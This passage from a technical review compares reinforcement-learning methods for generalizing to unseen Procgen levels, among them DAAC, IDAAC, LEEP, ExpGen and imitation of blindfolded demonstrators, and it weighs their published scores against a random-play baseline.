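These newer results come from changes to the encoder, the images, the amount of data and the stability of value learning, and none of these changes penalizes differences between levels or domains. We therefore don't know whether such a penalty would still improve the stronger agents. The gains might add up if architecture and penalties address different problems, but they might also overlap, since a wider encoder or average pooling could remove the same dependence on irrelevant details that a penalty targets.

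A direct test would use one of the newer encoders to train four versions of an agent, with shared or separate networks and with or without the penalty. Each version would need its own tuning, because settings chosen for a 2021 network may not suit a larger one. The test would also have to compare adding the penalty with using the same amount of computation for a bigger network.

Small effects would take many runs to detect. The published difference between DAAC and IDAAC is 1.4 points, and both methods' scores vary by about 6 points from run to run. For a 1.4-point difference to be twice its standard error, each method would need about 150 runs on all 16 games. Raileanu and Fergus used ten. By the same calculation, an effect of 10 points, about the size of DAAC's published lead over PPG, would need only three or four runs, but it could still depend on one or two games.

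## Games and measurements where the gains vanish

The averages on Procgen hide games in which separate networks and the time-order adversary bring little or no benefit on new levels. Maze, Heist and Jumper are three of them. Each pays 10 points for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, so a score of 5.6 means that the agent solved 56% of the levels. Raileanu and Fergus report these results over ten runs:

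| Game | Method | Training levels | Unseen levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | PPO | 9.1 ± 0.2 | 5.5 ± 0.3 | 3.6 |
| Maze | DAAC | 6.6 ± 0.4 | 5.5 ± 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Maze | IDAAC | 6.4 ± 0.5 | 5.6 ± 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Heist | PPO | 7.1 ± 0.5 | 2.5 ± 0.6 | 4.6 |
| Heist | DAAC | 5.2 ± 0.7 | 3.3 ± 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Heist | IDAAC | 4.5 ± 0.3 | 3.5 ± 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Jumper | PPO | 8.3 ± 0.2 | 5.9 ± 0.2 | 2.4 |
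| Jumper | DAAC | 8.6 ± 0.3 | 6.5 ± 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Jumper | IDAAC | 8.7 ± 0.2 | 6.3 ± 0.2 | 2.4 |

On Maze, IDAAC's gap between training and test scores is less than a quarter of PPO's, but almost all of the reduction comes from lower training scores. IDAAC memorized fewer mazes, scoring 2.7 points less than PPO on the training levels and only 0.1 points more on new ones. DAAC, which has no adversary, already shows most of the drop in training score, so the drop is mainly due to the separate networks and their training schedule.

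On Heist, the gap shrinks by 3.6 points, of which 2.6 come from lower training scores and 1.0 from higher scores on new levels. The increase on new levels may not be a real gain, because random play also solves about three in ten Heist levels. On Jumper, IDAAC scores 0.4 points more than PPO on both training and new levels, so it plays slightly better but doesn't improve generalization.

Longer training does not seem to help. Zisselman and colleagues trained IDAAC on Maze and Jumper for 100 million steps, four times the usual number. Its score on new levels peaked at around 25 million steps, then stagnated or fell.

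### When the solution depends on the layout

Zisselman and colleagues argue that invariance cannot be enough in games like Maze and Heist. A BigFish agent can ignore the colors of the fish without performing worse, but in Maze the route to the cheese differs from level to level, so a policy has to act differently in each maze to solve it. For the same reason, useful features cannot have zero information about the level.

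A hidden-maze experiment took invariance of the observations to an extreme. It fixed the colors and blacked out the corridors and the goal, so the agent saw only a green spot marking its own position. An agent with memory solved 85% of its 128 training mazes, but across ten runs its success on new mazes never rose above that of the untrained network.

An attempted step either succeeds or hits a wall, so it gives the agent at most one bit of information about which maze it is in. Seven bits are enough to identify one of 128 mazes, so in principle the agent can use a few well-chosen attempted steps to work out which memorized route to follow.

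A general solution also existed, since an agent that keeps a wall on its right will eventually explore the whole maze. Zisselman and colleagues use this rule as a benchmark for exploration. Training did not favor this rule, because a memorized route is shorter and discounting gives shorter routes a higher return.

The experiment shows that making observations alike does not make an agent's behavior generalize when the agent has a memory. Zisselman and colleagues also say it demonstrates why methods like IDAAC fail on Maze, but it supports that claim only weakly, because the IDAAC agent has no memory and sees the entire maze. Its difficulty is learning from 200 examples how to read a layout, which the hidden-maze agent never had the chance to do.

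### Acting under uncertainty about the level

Ghosh and colleagues approach the problem from a different direction. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see everything that matters. They point out that a new level is such a problem even when the whole level is on the screen, because a limited set of training levels leaves the agent unsure how to interpret what it sees. They call this an epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" refers to uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. The agent should then maximize

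$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid \mathcal{D})}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

Here 𝒟 is the training experience, M is any decision process still plausible given 𝒟, and J_M(π) is the return of policy π in M. Ordinary training maximizes the average return on only the training levels, where the agent can become certain of everything.

Suppose an agent without memory reaches a junction in a new maze and judges that the cheese is to the left with a probability of 60%. If it always goes left, it earns 10 points in 60% of such mazes. In the others, it walks into a dead end, comes back, sees the same screen and goes left again until time runs out, so it averages 6 points. Now suppose it picks a direction at random each time and a wrong turn costs ten steps. With γ = 0.999, its expected return is

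$$10\times\frac{0.5}{1-0.5\times0.999^{10}}\approx 9.9$$

Randomness adds almost 4 points here, although the agent's features and beliefs are the same with or without it. On a training maze where the agent has learned the solution, randomness only wastes time, so training removes it.

LEEP, the ensemble method that Ghosh and colleagues built on this idea, makes the agent act more randomly where the ensemble's policies disagree. When Zisselman and colleagues ran it on all the Procgen games, it scored higher than their PPO agents on unseen levels of Maze (6.6 vs. 5.6) and Heist (4.5 vs. 2.4), but far lower on unseen levels of StarPilot (3.2 vs. 24.9) and Miner (1.1 vs. 7.8). LEEP scored only 5.3 and 1.9 on the training levels of StarPilot and Miner, so its poor results there came from a failure to learn rather than a failure to generalize.

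### Exploring when an ensemble disagrees

Random actions are an inefficient way to search a maze because the agent keeps undoing its own steps. Zisselman and colleagues therefore trained a separate policy to explore, and called the method Explore to Generalize (ExpGen).

The exploration policy ignores the game's points. Its reward at each step is

$$r_I(s_t)=\ln\big\lVert \bar s_t-\bar s_t^{\,\text{near}}\big\rVert$$

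where s̄_t is the current screen, shrunk to 21 by 21 pixels, and s̄_t^near is the second most similar screen from earlier in the episode. The reward is high when the screen looks unlike anything the agent has recently seen. In Maze, the trained policy walks through every corridor and avoids the cheese, because eating it ends the episode and with it the supply of new screens. This policy needs a memory to know where it has already been.

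Exploration carried over to new levels much better than point-scoring did. With 200 training mazes, the exploration policy lost 1.7% of its reward on new mazes, while an ordinary agent lost 38.8%. In Jumper the losses were 8.5% and 27.5%. These percentages compare different kinds of reward and are not adjusted for what a random policy would earn. In a later search over settings, the version that ExpGen uses lost 7.7% on Maze, still far less than 38.8%. One explanation from Zisselman and colleagues is that an exploration policy has nothing to memorize about where the rewards are.

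The full method works as follows:

1. Train the exploration policy and, separately, an ensemble of ten ordinary policies on the same 200 levels.
2. On a new level, sample an action from each of the ten policies.
3. If enough of them agree, take that action. The threshold is six of ten in Maze, eight in Heist and four in Jumper.
4. If they don't, hand control to the exploration policy for a short, random number of steps, then consult the ensemble again. The random length keeps the agent from shuttling between two positions where the two kinds of policy undo each other's moves.

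The ten policies can come from any algorithm, including IDAAC. These are the mean scores on unseen levels over ten runs:

| Game | PPO | LEEP | IDAAC | ExpGen with PPO | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 4.4 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 23.6 |
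| Climber | 5.4 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

With PPO policies, ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes and 74% of new Heist levels, far more than any method in the 2021 comparison. Its gain on Jumper was under a point.

On Maze, most of ExpGen's gain over a single PPO agent came from directed exploration. ExpGen scored 8.2 and PPO scored 5.6, but keeping the ensemble and replacing the exploration policy with random actions scored only 6.2. Ensemble size mattered little, since four networks scored 8.0. Training one agent on a weighted sum of points and exploration reward also improved on PPO, but did not match ExpGen.

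Combining ExpGen with IDAAC keeps IDAAC's high scores on BigFish and Plunder and most of ExpGen's improvement on Maze and Heist. The combination clearly beats both methods only in Climber. In Maze and Heist, it does slightly worse than ExpGen with PPO policies, so the invariance method adds nothing in the games where exploration matters most. Neither method helps much in Dodgeball.

The comparison favors ExpGen in two respects. ExpGen trains eleven networks for 25 million steps each, or 275 million in all, though the longer IDAAC runs suggest that a single agent would not have benefited from the extra steps. The researchers also chose the agreement threshold separately for each game. In five games, including StarPilot and CoinRun, they set it to one, which switches exploration off because a single policy is always enough to meet that threshold.

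### Invariance that keeps the layout

These results count against the invariances tried on Maze, but they don't rule out better ones. IDAAC hides the order of time steps, which has little to do with solving a maze. WAPPO, which did worse than PPO on hard Maze levels, can blur the layout. A more suitable penalty would train the agent to ignore only changes that don't affect the route, such as the color of the walls. It could also require the agent's action to change with the maze, so that, for example, mirroring the maze mirrors the action.

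Among the methods in the 2021 comparison, UCB-DrAC comes closest to this because it compares an image with an altered copy of itself. It scored 6.3 ± 0.1 on unseen mazes, the highest in that table, and 8.5 on the training mazes. Its gain over PPO is small but consistent, and it came without losing most of the training performance, unlike IDAAC's smaller gap. Garcin and colleagues report that combining UCB-DrAC with prioritized level replay significantly improved test scores in Maze. Ignoring appearances solves only part of the problem, since UCB-DrAC's 6.3 is still 2 points below ExpGen's score.

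Another possibility is to make the behavior less specific to the level, rather than the features. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, tested this with imitation learning. People played 200 levels each of Maze and Heist, 20 times per level. One group saw the whole level and mostly took the shortest route. The other group saw only the area around the character and had to search, averaging 51.6 steps per maze instead of 28.6. The researchers then trained a network with memory to copy each group, giving both networks images of the whole level.

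Both agents came close to the maximum score on the training levels. On new levels, the agent that copied the blindfolded players kept improving during training, while the other slowly got worse. The blindfolded players' longer recordings don't explain the difference. In a test with 100 mazes, the researchers gave the second agent 4,600 recordings instead of 2,000 to equalize the number of steps, and it still overfitted.

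They also derive a bound on how far the copied agent falls short of the best policy on new levels:

$$\text{shortfall}\ \lesssim\ RH\left(\mathcal{E}_{\text{gen}}+\mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}}+\sqrt{\frac{I\,|A|\ln(|A|/\delta)}{m}}+\frac{\ln(|\Pi|\,m/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

R is the highest possible return, H the length of an episode, |A| the number of actions and |Π| the number of policies the network could represent. There are *m* demonstrated levels with *n* recordings each, and *I* is the information about the level that the demonstrator uses. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Halving *I* reduces the third term as much as doubling the number of levels.

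Blindfolding the demonstrator can increase the first term, ℰ_gen, which measures how often the demonstrator's action differs from the optimal one. Zisselman and colleagues argue that ℰ_gen can be zero when only success counts, since a roundabout route that reaches the goal is then as good as a direct one. If steps are penalized, the blindfold does increase ℰ_gen.

This result differs from that of the hidden-maze experiment, in which hiding the layout led to severe memorization. The difference probably comes from how the players learned. The PPO agent practiced the same 128 hidden mazes repeatedly and was rewarded for finding shortcuts. The human players had only 20 recorded games per level and presumably relied on general search habits. Hiding information from the player therefore helps only if the player does not recover it through practice.

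The 2025 paper describes progress on Maze and Heist before ExpGen as minor improvements over a random walk. Checking this requires knowing what a random walk scores on each game.

### The random floor

In September 2026, Keshari compared trained PPO agents with a random floor, which is the return of a policy that picks uniformly among the 15 actions, on the same levels and with the same evaluation code. The agents were trained on 200 levels of eight games, which did not include Maze or Jumper. Training ran for 8 million steps with two encoders and three seeds each, for six runs per game. Three of the games, including Heist, also had runs of 25 million steps. Each agent and the random policy played 384 episodes on the training levels and 384 on a fixed set of 100 unseen levels.

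Each trained agent played in two ways. Sampled play draws each action from the policy's probabilities, as in training. Greedy play always takes the most probable action. These are the scores on unseen levels after 8 million steps, apart from Heist:

| Game | Random floor | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
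| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In Miner, the same network scores five times as high as random play when it samples its actions, but only half as high as random play when it always takes the most probable action (greedy play). In FruitBot, greedy play scores higher than sampling in all six runs, so no single correction can convert sampled scores into greedy ones.

The junction example suggests why greedy play can be worse than chance. An unsure agent still gives one action a slightly higher probability than the rest, and if that action is wrong, greedy play repeats it every time the agent returns to the same screen. Keshari considers this plausible and also tested a rival explanation based on Procgen's duplicate actions. If a policy splits its preference for "left" among three equivalent buttons, the most probable single button may be for a different move. Adding up the probabilities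 of equivalent actions before choosing should fix that, but the scores in Miner and Heist stayed below the floor.

Keshari also inspected the code of 12 Procgen projects. Eleven test agents on unseen levels, and all eleven use sampled play for methods like PPO. Nine of them use it without explicitly selecting it in their evaluation code. The released code for DAAC and IDAAC is among these nine, so their published scores most likely come from sampled play.

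### Heist against the floor

Heist is the game where the floor changes the picture most. The table gives means and standard errors:

| Training steps | Levels | Random floor | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | Training | 3.54 ± 0.24 | 4.42 ± 0.29 | 1.16 ± 0.14 |
| 8 million | Unseen | 3.15 ± 0.24 | 2.88 ± 0.21 | 0.45 ± 0.14 |
| 25 million | Training | 3.54 ± 0.24 | 6.94 ± 0.14 | 3.55 ± 0.23 |
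| 25 million | Unseen | 3.15 ± 0.24 | 3.00 ± 0.20 | 0.92 ± 0.13 |

The longer runs raised the sampled score on training levels from 4.42 to 6.94, well above random play, but the score on unseen levels remained statistically indistinguishable from random play. These runs also used 256 parallel games instead of 16, so training length was not the only change. After 8 million steps, the 95% interval for the difference on unseen levels runs from 0.86 points below random play to 0.31 above, so the agent could still be better or worse than random play.

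The random policy has a gap of 0.39 points between the two sets of levels, though it cannot have memorized anything. The sampled training levels may have been a little easier, but the difference is also small enough to be chance. Either way, a reader needs to know this to interpret the trained agent's gap of 1.54 points after 8 million steps.

By this measure, random play scores 3.15 on Heist, between the published scores of 2.5 for PPO and 3.5 for IDAAC. IDAAC's 1-point gain counts as a 40% improvement in a PPO-normalized average, but the first 0.65 points only bring the score up to random play, so the gain may mostly reflect an agent that stopped doing worse than chance. Like a greedy agent, a PPO agent can do worse than chance because training concentrates its policy on fewer actions, which makes it more likely to repeat its mistakes.

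The comparison is only approximate, because the evaluation code differed. Raileanu and Fergus tested on the full distribution of levels rather than a fixed set of 100, and Keshari's trainer left out the usual rescaling of rewards. Even within Keshari's own code, the difference between two encoders on unseen Heist levels was statistically significant on one draw of levels (p = 0.028) but not on another (p = 0.27). IDAAC's lead over the floor is about 1.4 times its standard error, too small to rule out chance even if the two evaluations had been identical.

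A second reference point leads to much the same conclusion. Procgen's lower limits for normalization are the scores of agents trained without seeing the screen. The limit is 3.5 for Heist, exactly IDAAC's score, and 5 for Maze, where IDAAC scored 5.6. In Jumper the limit is 3, so IDAAC's 6.3 and PPO's 5.9 are both clearly better than blind play. ExpGen's 7.4 on Heist is far above both reference points, which shows that 200 levels are enough to learn something useful about the game.

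Keshari's agents were weaker than standard ones in several games. Beating random play doesn't make an agent good, but if a method's agents fail to beat it on new levels, there is not yet evidence that the method generalizes, however small the gap between their scores on training levels and new ones.

### What happens with more training levels

An invariance penalty is supposed to make up for a shortage of levels, so its benefit should shrink as levels become plentiful. Few experiments test this directly. Raileanu and Fergus varied the number of levels for PPO but trained DAAC and IDAAC only on 200, so their results don't show when PPO would catch up if all three had more levels.

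Training on more levels can teach an agent some of the same insensitivity to appearance. In the test with redrawn backgrounds, the features of a PPO agent trained on 10,000 levels sometimes changed less than those of DAAC and IDAAC agents trained on 200 levels. The PPO agent had no invariance penalty or separate policy and value networks, but it had seen too many backgrounds for any of them to be a useful cue.

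The experiments with blindfolded demonstrators provide a more direct comparison, though for a different method. Zisselman and colleagues also had people guide a robot arm to insert pegs into holes, with the shape of the hole either visible or masked. Copying the blindfolded people worked better on new shapes in every case, but the advantage was larger with two training shapes than with five. Their bound follows the same trend, because its third term is proportional to √(I/m). Going from 200 to 10,000 levels would therefore shrink the blindfold's contribution to the bound by a factor of about seven. The actual benefit could shrink faster or slower, since this is only a bound.

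In the linear control problem that Sonar and colleagues used to test invariant policy optimization, the fixed-encoder version's lead over gradient descent grew from 18.9 with two training domains to 25.6 with ten. But ten domains were far too few to expose all 1,000 distractors as unreliable. Five domains are just enough for 100 distractors, and in that setting the method lost its lead over the overparameterized baseline.
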